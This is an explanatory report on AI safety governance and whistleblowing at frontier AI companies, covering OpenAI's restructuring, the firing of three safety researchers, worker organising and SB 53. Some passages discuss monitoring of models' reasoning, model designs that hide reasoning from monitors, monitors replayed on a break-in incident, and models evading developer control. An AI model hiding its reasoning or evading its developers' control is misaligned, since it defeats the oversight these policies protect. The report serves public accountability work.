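Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of safety frameworks, using 65 criteria with fixed weights. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Meta scored one percentage point more than Google DeepMind, although it is well behind it in the institute's index. The two results are compatible because SaferAI rewarded explicit commitments, while the institute also counted testing and research. Agreement between the scorecards is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators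 and evidence in the part of its index that covers frameworks. SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

There is little evidence that scorecards change conduct. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework, but it may have published it because legal deadlines were approaching in Europe and the United States. xAI, which had received a D in the previous edition, stopped answering the questionnaire. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that all four top-ranked companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. Anthropic still came first, as the leading companies can keep their places in the ranking if they all weaken their pledges.

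### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and from 2019 the non-profit controlled a company that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit would have held shares but lost control of the company.

State attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI's non-profit was incorporated in Delaware and had its headquarters in California, so campaigners appealed to Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. A coalition of Californian charities and foundations wanted Bonta to make sure the non-profit received full value for its assets. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked both attorneys general to keep the non-profit in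 charge.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that its non-profit would keep control, after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The parties settled the final terms in October.

| Term | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Non-profit holds shares without control | Non-profit appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Non-profit's stake | For financial advisers to determine | About 26%, with more if the share price rises over tenfold after 15 years |
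| Safety decisions | Directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests | Directors consider only the mission; a non-profit committee can halt a release |
| Limit on investors' returns | Removed | Removed |

The campaign won its main demand but did not preserve the limit on returns. The non-profit may also have less control in practice than it has formally, because almost the same people sat on both boards when the deal closed.

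The attorneys general deserve most of the credit. They could block the plan, and Jennings had told a court in December 2024, before most of the public campaign, that she was reviewing it. A lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Musk added pressure. A funding round did too, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could sharply cut its contribution if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025. The campaigners probably helped by supplying arguments and making it politically awkward to approve the original plan.

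### OpenAI's legal demands to non-profits

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. The subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents, were part of OpenAI's defence against Musk's lawsuit.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who funded these groups and whether they had coordinated with Musk. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring. The question had some basis, since Musk had once given money to the Future of Life Institute, but Encode and the Midas Project said he did not fund them.

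The demands went well beyond funding. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for Encode's communications about SB 53, which the group was then sponsoring. Kwon's explanation does not account for that request. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted a record of everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists, and that insurers afterwards refused to cover the group.

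The subpoenas also damaged OpenAI's reputation. When Calvin described his subpoena in October 2025, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company. But a small non-profit has to pay lawyers even if it never hands over a document, so subpoenas can deter criticism even if they don't succeed in court.

### Letters and resignations

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. It had 1,224 signatures within about a day and more than 1,300 by September. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown, which people could support without wanting a slowdown yet.

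According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. The letter contained no demands of the companies, so it was hardly a case of staff putting pressure on their employers. It may have made it easier for executives to go further. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September and that Altman agreed. But the Hugging Face break-in had become public shortly before the letter and could explain much of this.

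Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September was more confrontational. He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Coxon's post had 140 million views by the next day (*The Singularity Paradox*, a newsletter essay). A commenter on the forum post *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* wrote that Coxon first found an interested journalist, then timed his announcement to coincide with a Wall Street Journal article.

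Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* describes what followed. Robert O'Callahan left Google, where he had worked on faster AI chips. About six members of Congress dropped in on a meeting with Nate Soares, an advocate of halting superintelligence research, to ask urgent questions. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters grew as much in a week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. These are gains in attention, and the break-in had already prepared the public for them. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI had also resigned with public warnings in February, before the break-in.

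Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with current and former AI company employees about the risk of human extinction. Mowshowitz says most are with former employees, because current ones face cultural pressure and sometimes lack permission to speak. The interviews therefore can't show how common such fears are. A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, cited by Fortune (2026), is older but a better guide. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI.

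Employees who stay and object also take risks. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information and were not fired for raising concerns. It has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot determine why they were fired.

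Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three urged OpenAI in a joint letter to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even if there are only two of them and they have no union. But the act excludes supervisors, and the Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy, so many senior researchers who run teams may have no protection.

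The demand must also concern the employees' own working conditions. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home to the state. It found that they had acted to help patients rather than to improve their own conditions. Researchers who refuse to train a model because it might endanger the public face the same difficulty.

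Other demands fit the law better. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against software that records their computer use to train AI. Their demand is plainly about working conditions. Safety campaigners can also ask for more staff on safety teams, a better whistleblowing policy or limits on the automation of researchers' jobs.

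Employees may still strike purely over public safety, but the company can fire them for it. Even during a protected strike over pay or conditions, the company can hire permanent replacements, though strikers who offer to return have a claim on later vacancies. The act gives little protection to anyone who leaks trade secrets.

### Proposals for staff organisations

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposes that safety-minded employees organise anyway. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports people who want to. Alexander expects informal groups rather than certified unions, because companies could hardly replace dozens of leading researchers at once. Such a group might demand that the company set a deadline for admitting the outside evaluators it promised, or disclose how it divides its computing power. The October firings suggest that being hard to replace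 protects a large group better than a few individuals.

His boldest idea is for staff at rival companies to coordinate. OpenAI's researchers could refuse to build a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, and Anthropic's researchers could promise to strike if Anthropic built one. Neither company would then need to fear that the other would race ahead.

Alexander admits this might be on the edge of legality. Antitrust law exempts unions that pursue their members' interests, but the Supreme Court has denied the exemption to unions that join with businesses to restrain competition. The arrangement would be harder to defend if executives quietly welcomed it, as he hopes they might.

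Google DeepMind staff in Britain are seeking formal union recognition. On 12 November two unions applied to a government arbitration body for a recognition ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The company says it has acted in good faith and respects employees' right to decide. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the union would represent 1,200 people and that organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, particularly work on automated killing. The law would oblige Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so staff would have to win the right to refuse work by other means.

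### Whether to leave or stay

Scott Alexander opposes campaigns that tell every worried employee to quit. Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's reasoning, then disputes it, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but is unlikely, so people should also prepare for a world without one. Safety would then depend on companies whose staff take the danger seriously. If those staff leave, their employers may replace them with people who are almost as able but much less worried.

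Mowshowitz agrees about preparing for both outcomes. But he thinks people need an extremely good reason to help build something that might kill everyone, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would do it. He accepts that a mass exit could weaken safety inside companies, but expects a few public resignations to do more good than harm. Employees who leave can also keep working on the problem from outside, so a fair comparison of staying and leaving has to include what they do next.

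Events at OpenAI in 2024 partly support Alexander. Eight people known for their safety concerns left within a few months, and the company closed its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling highly capable AI. But the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, said OpenAI had already been putting products ahead of safety, so the departures may have been a result of declining attention to safety as well as a cause. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company, and the resulting publicity led OpenAI to release former staff from non-disparagement agreements, which he could not easily have achieved from inside.

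Whether resigning reduces the danger may depend on the job. A researcher who makes models more capable stops contributing to the danger by leaving, but one who monitors them removes a safeguard. Public resignations probably also lose their effect with repetition, since newspapers will give later ones less coverage.

Both choices depend on companies still needing their researchers. Lovely argues that employees' power is near its peak because they are building systems to do their own jobs, and Alexander thinks those systems could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027.

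## How an insider's warning travels, and who helps

An employee who wants to object, whether they stay or leave, has to get the warning to someone who can act on it. This usually means noticing a danger, judging how serious it is, telling managers, seeing a lawyer, choosing an outside recipient and dealing with the consequences. People can give up at any of these stages, and several non-profits exist to help them continue.

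### Noticing a danger and judging it

Insiders often see only part of a problem. An engineer might notice that nobody on her team reads a monitoring system's alerts, but not know whether another team does. Asking colleagues could settle the question, but it would draw attention to her. Asking a friend at another company could breach her confidentiality agreement.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in 2024, runs a service for this stage called Third Opinion. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes it as a secure platform where insiders anonymously consult independent experts without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask how quickly a well-run company normally reviews such alerts. An expert could tell her whether weeks of delay are unusual, but could not judge her employer's system from a question that leaves out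 its details.

### Raising it inside the company

Most insiders try their employer first. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that almost all of them had tried an official channel before they approached the press or legislators. Going to managers gives the company a chance to fix the problem quickly, but it also reveals who is worried.

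A warning can be correct and still have no effect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter from House Democrats about two OpenAI employees. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, the employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the letter, which cites The New York Times. In October OpenAI said that its new monitors, replayed on the incident, flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That supports the employees' judgement, although an incident is easier to detect with a monitor built after it happened.

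The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff took security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board from before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

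Some employees with concerns never make a complaint. AIWI's campaign page on company policies, *AI Companies*, quotes an insider who felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal reporting.

Support groups give different advice about reporting a problem internally. AIWI suggests that insiders first ask whether senior managers already know about the problem, how the company treated people who complained before, and whether the people who receive reports are independent of management. The National Whistleblower Center, an older American group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, whose duty is to the company. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues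 on retaliation cases that employees brought against companies under federal law. In more than nine out of ten of these cases, the employee had reported the problem internally. But if most people report internally first, they will make up most of the retaliation cases even if every route is equally dangerous, so the figure does not prove that internal reporting is riskier.

### Taking legal advice

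AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating any high-stakes concern, even inside the company. The lawyer reads the employee's confidentiality agreement, severance terms and share agreements, looking for clauses that let the company take equity back. The lawyer then works out whether any law protects the planned disclosure and how the employee can lawfully document the problem. An employee who copies files before getting this advice may give the company grounds for dismissal.

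AI researchers have particular reasons to hesitate to speak out. Much of their pay comes as equity, and non-citizens who lose their jobs may also lose their right to stay in the country. AIWI's *Publications* lists a July 2026 guide that recommends legislators address both problems, which it says existing law does not.

The main support organisations do different work, so an insider may need more than one of them.

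| Organisation | What it supplies | Whom it suits best | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI | Technical advice through Third Opinion, introductions to lawyers, grants for legal defence | An insider at a frontier AI company who is unsure how serious a concern is | It passes the legal work to others |
| Psst | An encrypted "safe" for information, and lawyers who look for others with the same concern | A tech worker who holds one piece of a larger picture | A deposit may wait a long time for a match |
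| National Whistleblower Center | Legal information and referrals to lawyers | Someone whose concern fits an existing law, such as one on securities fraud | Many AI dangers break no existing law |
| Whistleblower Aid | Free legal representation and secure contact | Someone ready to make a lawful disclosure to the authorities | It can represent only a few people |
| The Signals Network | Legal, psychological and practical support | Someone who is dealing with the press or already facing retaliation | It cannot restore a lost career |

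These groups also work together. Psst co-founder Jennifer Gibson helped AIWI review OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, and The Signals Network is a partner in AIWI's directory of lawyers and support groups. So their agreement on a point is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### Choosing whom to tell

Regulators can demand documents, and the law tends to protect insiders who report to them better than those who report to anyone else. The European Union opened a secure reporting tool for AI whistleblowers in November 2025, and California's attorney general takes reports there. Legislators can hold hearings and embarrass a company, but a single legislator cannot order it to change anything. Journalists can publish within days and conceal a source's name. An insider who goes straight to the public, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic, reaches the most people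 but cannot take the disclosure back.

AIWI reports that none of the frontier AI company employees it surveyed were confident that government would understand or act on their concerns. Its summary does not give the number of respondents or explain how AIWI found them. If ten randomly chosen insiders all lacked confidence, a 95% confidence interval would still allow for about a quarter of all insiders being confident. With 100 respondents, the limit would be about 3%. The respondents were probably not a random sample, since people who distrust official channels have more reason to answer a whistleblowing group's questions. The survey shows that some insiders lack confidence in government, but not how common this is.

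An anonymous source can still be identified. AIWI describes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal records and identify which employees had seen the information. If a story describes a meeting that only four people attended, the company has few people to suspect, even if the reporter withholds the source's name. The insider can leave out details that few people know, but the story then becomes harder to verify and easier for the company to deny.

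### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so they could not warn colleagues who were about to leave.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. Estimates of the equity he put at risk run from about $1.7 million to nearly $2 million, and AIWI says it made up 85% of his family's net worth. In May the news site Vox reported on the agreements. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause allowing it to do so. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI said it would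 not cancel vested equity, and it released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements unless the promise was mutual.

AIWI, citing a post on the forum LessWrong, says the agreements had bound more than 500 people and that only five have publicly confirmed their release. Those five confirmations are a poor guide to how many are still bound, because people who were released have no duty to announce it.

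Kokotajlo and 12 others published the "Right to Warn" letter on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and six signed anonymously. They asked frontier AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not use non-disparagement agreements, or threats to people's equity, to stop criticism about risk.
- Staff and former staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
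- Companies would support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let employees decide for themselves when the other channels had failed. Transformer reports that executives fear staff could release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Without that principle, a company could set up a reporting channel, ignore the reports it received and still punish anyone who took a concern outside it.

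In July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require them to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI denied ever barring such reports. It published its whistleblowing policy in October.

The publicity almost certainly caused OpenAI to retreat on its exit agreements, which it had used for years and dropped within about a week of Vox's first report. Kokotajlo's influence on legislation is much less certain. AIWI says that his case influenced California's SB 53, but also says on the same page that the direct link between his case and policy is unknown.

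### What happened to people who spoke

AIWI published a collection of 22 cases in March 2026, with help from Blueprint for Free Speech, another whistleblower support group. AIWI selected the cases from more than 70 it reviewed. Six concern named people and 16 concern anonymous sources.

| Person and company | Concern | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Agreements that silenced former staff | Public scrutiny and the "Right to Warn" letter |
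| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Harm that the company knew about and concealed | Her testimony shaped online safety laws in the EU and Britain |
| Jack Poulson, Google | A secret, censored search engine for China | He resigned, and Google ended the project |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Suppression of her research on AI risks | She lost her job; Congress made inquiries and Google reorganised its AI ethics work |
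| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Vehicle safety | His reports contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles; he won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexualised output from an image generator | Microsoft changed some safety features but kept selling the product |

AIWI reports that all six whistleblowers tried internal channels first and that every case led to some change at the company. This does not show that whistleblowing usually works, because AIWI chose these cases from a much longer list, and warnings that change nothing seldom get enough coverage to be included. AIWI also relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their accounts. Only Kokotajlo worked for a company whose main business is frontier AI, so the other five cases are a less certain guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic would do.

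Outcomes for the six insiders varied widely. Three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company he criticised. Krupski's case shows that winning in court is not always a full remedy. At least three had legal support, and AIWI thinks the true number is higher.

The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and all became public through journalists. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had sometimes tested earlier versions than the ones it released. In another, a 200-page Meta document permitted chatbots to hold romantic conversations with minors. After journalists reported this, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. This is good evidence that the report influenced officials, because they were responding to a specific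 document that nobody outside Meta had seen before.

OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 cases and xAI for five. These numbers are a poor measure of which company behaves worst, because reporters pay more attention to some companies and staff at others may be too frightened to talk.

### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

Employees need to know the rules of an internal channel to judge it, and outsiders need them to compare companies. In July 2025 AIWI and a coalition of scholars and non-profits called on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI tracks six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its full policy. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and the share of whistleblowers who later left.

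Only OpenAI had reached Level 1 when the campaign began, and the campaign didn't prompt this because OpenAI had published its policy nine months earlier. In December 2025 Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish a policy, and by late January AIWI had written that Anthropic had released one on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Yet AIWI's table still listed only OpenAI in June 2026. AIWI may have judged Anthropic's policy too narrow for Level 1, or it may not have updated the table. Two of the six companies have therefore reached Level 1 if a policy on one kind of concern is enough, and one has if it isn't. None has reached Level 2, although a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, found that 54% publish statistics on whistleblowing cases.

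AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, praised Anthropic for publishing its full whistleblowing policy without a scandal or direct pressure from regulators. But SB 53, which requires large developers to give staff an anonymous channel, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law gave Anthropic a reason to write its rules down at that time, though it does not require companies to publish a full policy.

OpenAI replaced its policy in January 2026. AIWI had sent the company 13 recommendations on the old version and found that the new one addressed eight of them at least in part.

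| | October 2024 policy | January 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 pages | 13 pages |
| Who handles reports | Mainly the legal team | A compliance team coordinates, but its independence is unclear |
| AI safety concerns | No clear category | A separate category, with review by subject experts |
| Replies to the whistleblower | No commitment | Acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days |
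| Appeals | None described | None described |
| Figures on how the system performs | None | None |

OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. An early draft could show whether the recommendations changed the policy, but neither side has published one. AIWI doubts that employees could enforce the new promises in court. US technology companies usually employ staff "at will", which lets them dismiss people without giving a reason, and a policy does not normally override that.

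Other companies have been less receptive. Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Wang when its longer policy was nine months old. Their case is hard to classify because they deny disclosing anything confidential. They say they raised concerns internally and talked to outside experts as part of their jobs.

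Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest chronology. Over the summer, researchers at several companies discussed new model designs that would write down less of their reasoning. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper that called this written reasoning a rare chance to see how AI makes decisions. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the new designs, and Balesni circulated it at OpenAI. In August Balesni helped write a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and then, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

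On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. About a week later OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings at the same time.

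The researchers say they never received a written explanation. The table combines the Journal's account with KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He used unsanctioned channels to talk to a third party, METR | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in |
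| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups, with the implication that he had leaked secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked for her old access to be removed, opened one message by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong. According to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, the company did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken.

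Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, that they had followed the working norms of the time. They denied being the source for The Information's story. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to reporters.

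Both sides agree that the researchers worked with outsiders on safety, that there was contact over Signal, and that OpenAI fired the researchers after a leak investigation. The public does not know what information OpenAI believes they mishandled, exactly what it had authorised Balesni to discuss, or who gave The Information its story. The disappearing messages make these questions harder to resolve. Korbak calls them basic security practice, and they protect a conversation if someone steals a phone. But they removed a record that might have cleared the researchers, and an investigator looking for a leak could easily see them as concealment.

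The timing favours the researchers' belief that the stated reasons were a pretext, since all three had recently pressed OpenAI on safety. Mowshowitz finds that most outside commentators side with them, partly because of the company's record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says he lost his job for taking security concerns to the board. But OpenAI also had good reason to fear leaks. The Information had just published one, and The Indian Express reports that in October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence either way, because employers often withhold details of dismissals for legal reasons. How OpenAI treated other staff would be better evidence. If it kept employees who had used Signal in the same way but had not campaigned on safety, the researchers' explanation would become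 much more likely.

### Developments since October

OpenAI told staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which were to admit outside safety auditors, keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and protect open discussion with outside researchers. Mowshowitz points out that the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. The researchers had also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside groups. Issuing those rules would demand more of OpenAI than expressing support, and would give staff better evidence of whether it meant what it said.

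Anthropic gave its employees such a rule later that month. According to the Hindustan Times report, it told them that they should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. Staff there therefore know in advance one category they may not share, but the rule would still have forbidden an employee to reveal the kind of design detail that OpenAI was trying to trace.

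Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked 11 sets of questions, including what the three had disclosed and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly. Their letter cannot compel a reply, and in October Democrats did not control the House committees that could issue a subpoena.

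On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to and must approve the researchers whom Transluce consults. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR story, reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards yet exist for such arrangements.

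Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This gives readers some warning that evidence is missing, but does little for the employee who supplied it. Wang had already said she worried that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A private lawyer is still the safer first contact for an employee who is not on Apollo's list and does not want OpenAI to know.

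## What whistleblower laws cover and where they stop

No US federal whistleblower law was written for AI workers, though a bill in Congress would cover the whole country. California has protected some AI workers since January 2026, and the European Union has extended its general whistleblower law to AI.

### The parts of a whistleblower law

A whistleblower law protects a disclosure only if it meets all of the law's conditions, so an employee who is right about a danger can still lose protection by telling the wrong person.

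| | Narrow law | Broad law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Current employees in certain jobs | Former staff, contractors and outside testers as well |
| What they may report | Breaches of particular laws | Serious dangers, legal or not |
| What they must believe | The report has to be true | A reasonable belief is enough, even if mistaken |
| Whom they may tell | One agency | Managers, any agency, legislators and sometimes the press |
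| What they can recover | Lost wages | Their job back, damages, and a court order that protects them during the case |
| Whether a contract can remove the right | The law does not mention contracts | Such contracts are void, and offering one is an offence |

Employers rarely admit to firing someone over a disclosure, so a case can depend heavily on who has to prove what. Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend a two-step test in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from AIWI and the think tank Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). The employee first shows that her disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. If a company dismisses an engineer for lateness a week after she writes to the attorney general, the timing may satisfy the first step. The company would then need good evidence that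 it fires people for lateness.

### Dangers that break no law

Congress has usually protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws for nuclear energy in 1978, federal staff in 1989 and, later, the airlines. AI workers must rely on more general laws, most of which protect only reports of illegal conduct. At publicly traded companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report securities fraud, as two whistleblower lawyers explain in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects reports of any breach of the law, but not reports of dangers that are legal. New York's law also protects reports of dangers to public health and safety.

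Legislators usually write safety rules after an accident, or once they understand how one could happen, so staff at a frontier AI company may see a danger before any rule covers it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body. They find it unclear whether any law would have protected that employee. An employee who reported the break-in afterwards could have described it as a possible computer crime, which is easier to fit into existing law, but the report would have come too late to prevent the attack.

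The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only for government employees. A federal official who tests a model can rely on it, while an engineer at the company that built the model cannot.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It gives most protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees may report a breach of the act's rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and honest statements, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

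The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
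- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very large harms. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack directed by a person does not count, however destructive. Hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened in separate incidents. The definition also sets no probability threshold for a "material" risk, so an engineer who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 billion loss cannot tell from the statute whether she may report it.

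The act also leaves unclear which employees it covers. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of a model's trained parameters if the theft causes a loss of property. A broad reading would therefore cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would cover only part of the safety team. The act does not protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. An earlier draft included contractors, but amendments removed them, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

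SB 53 also indirectly protects employees outside the safety team. Section 1102.5 already protected any employee who reports a breach of the law, and SB 53 made many company promises legally binding. If a large developer violates its published safety framework, hides a serious incident or misleads the public about its safeguards, any of its employees can now report that to the authorities with legal protection. This may help more people than the clause on catastrophic risk, since employees don't have to estimate deaths or damage. But a company can reduce what its staff may report by making its framework vaguer.

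A covered employee may take her concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate. The act does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The act does not protect disclosures to the press or the public.

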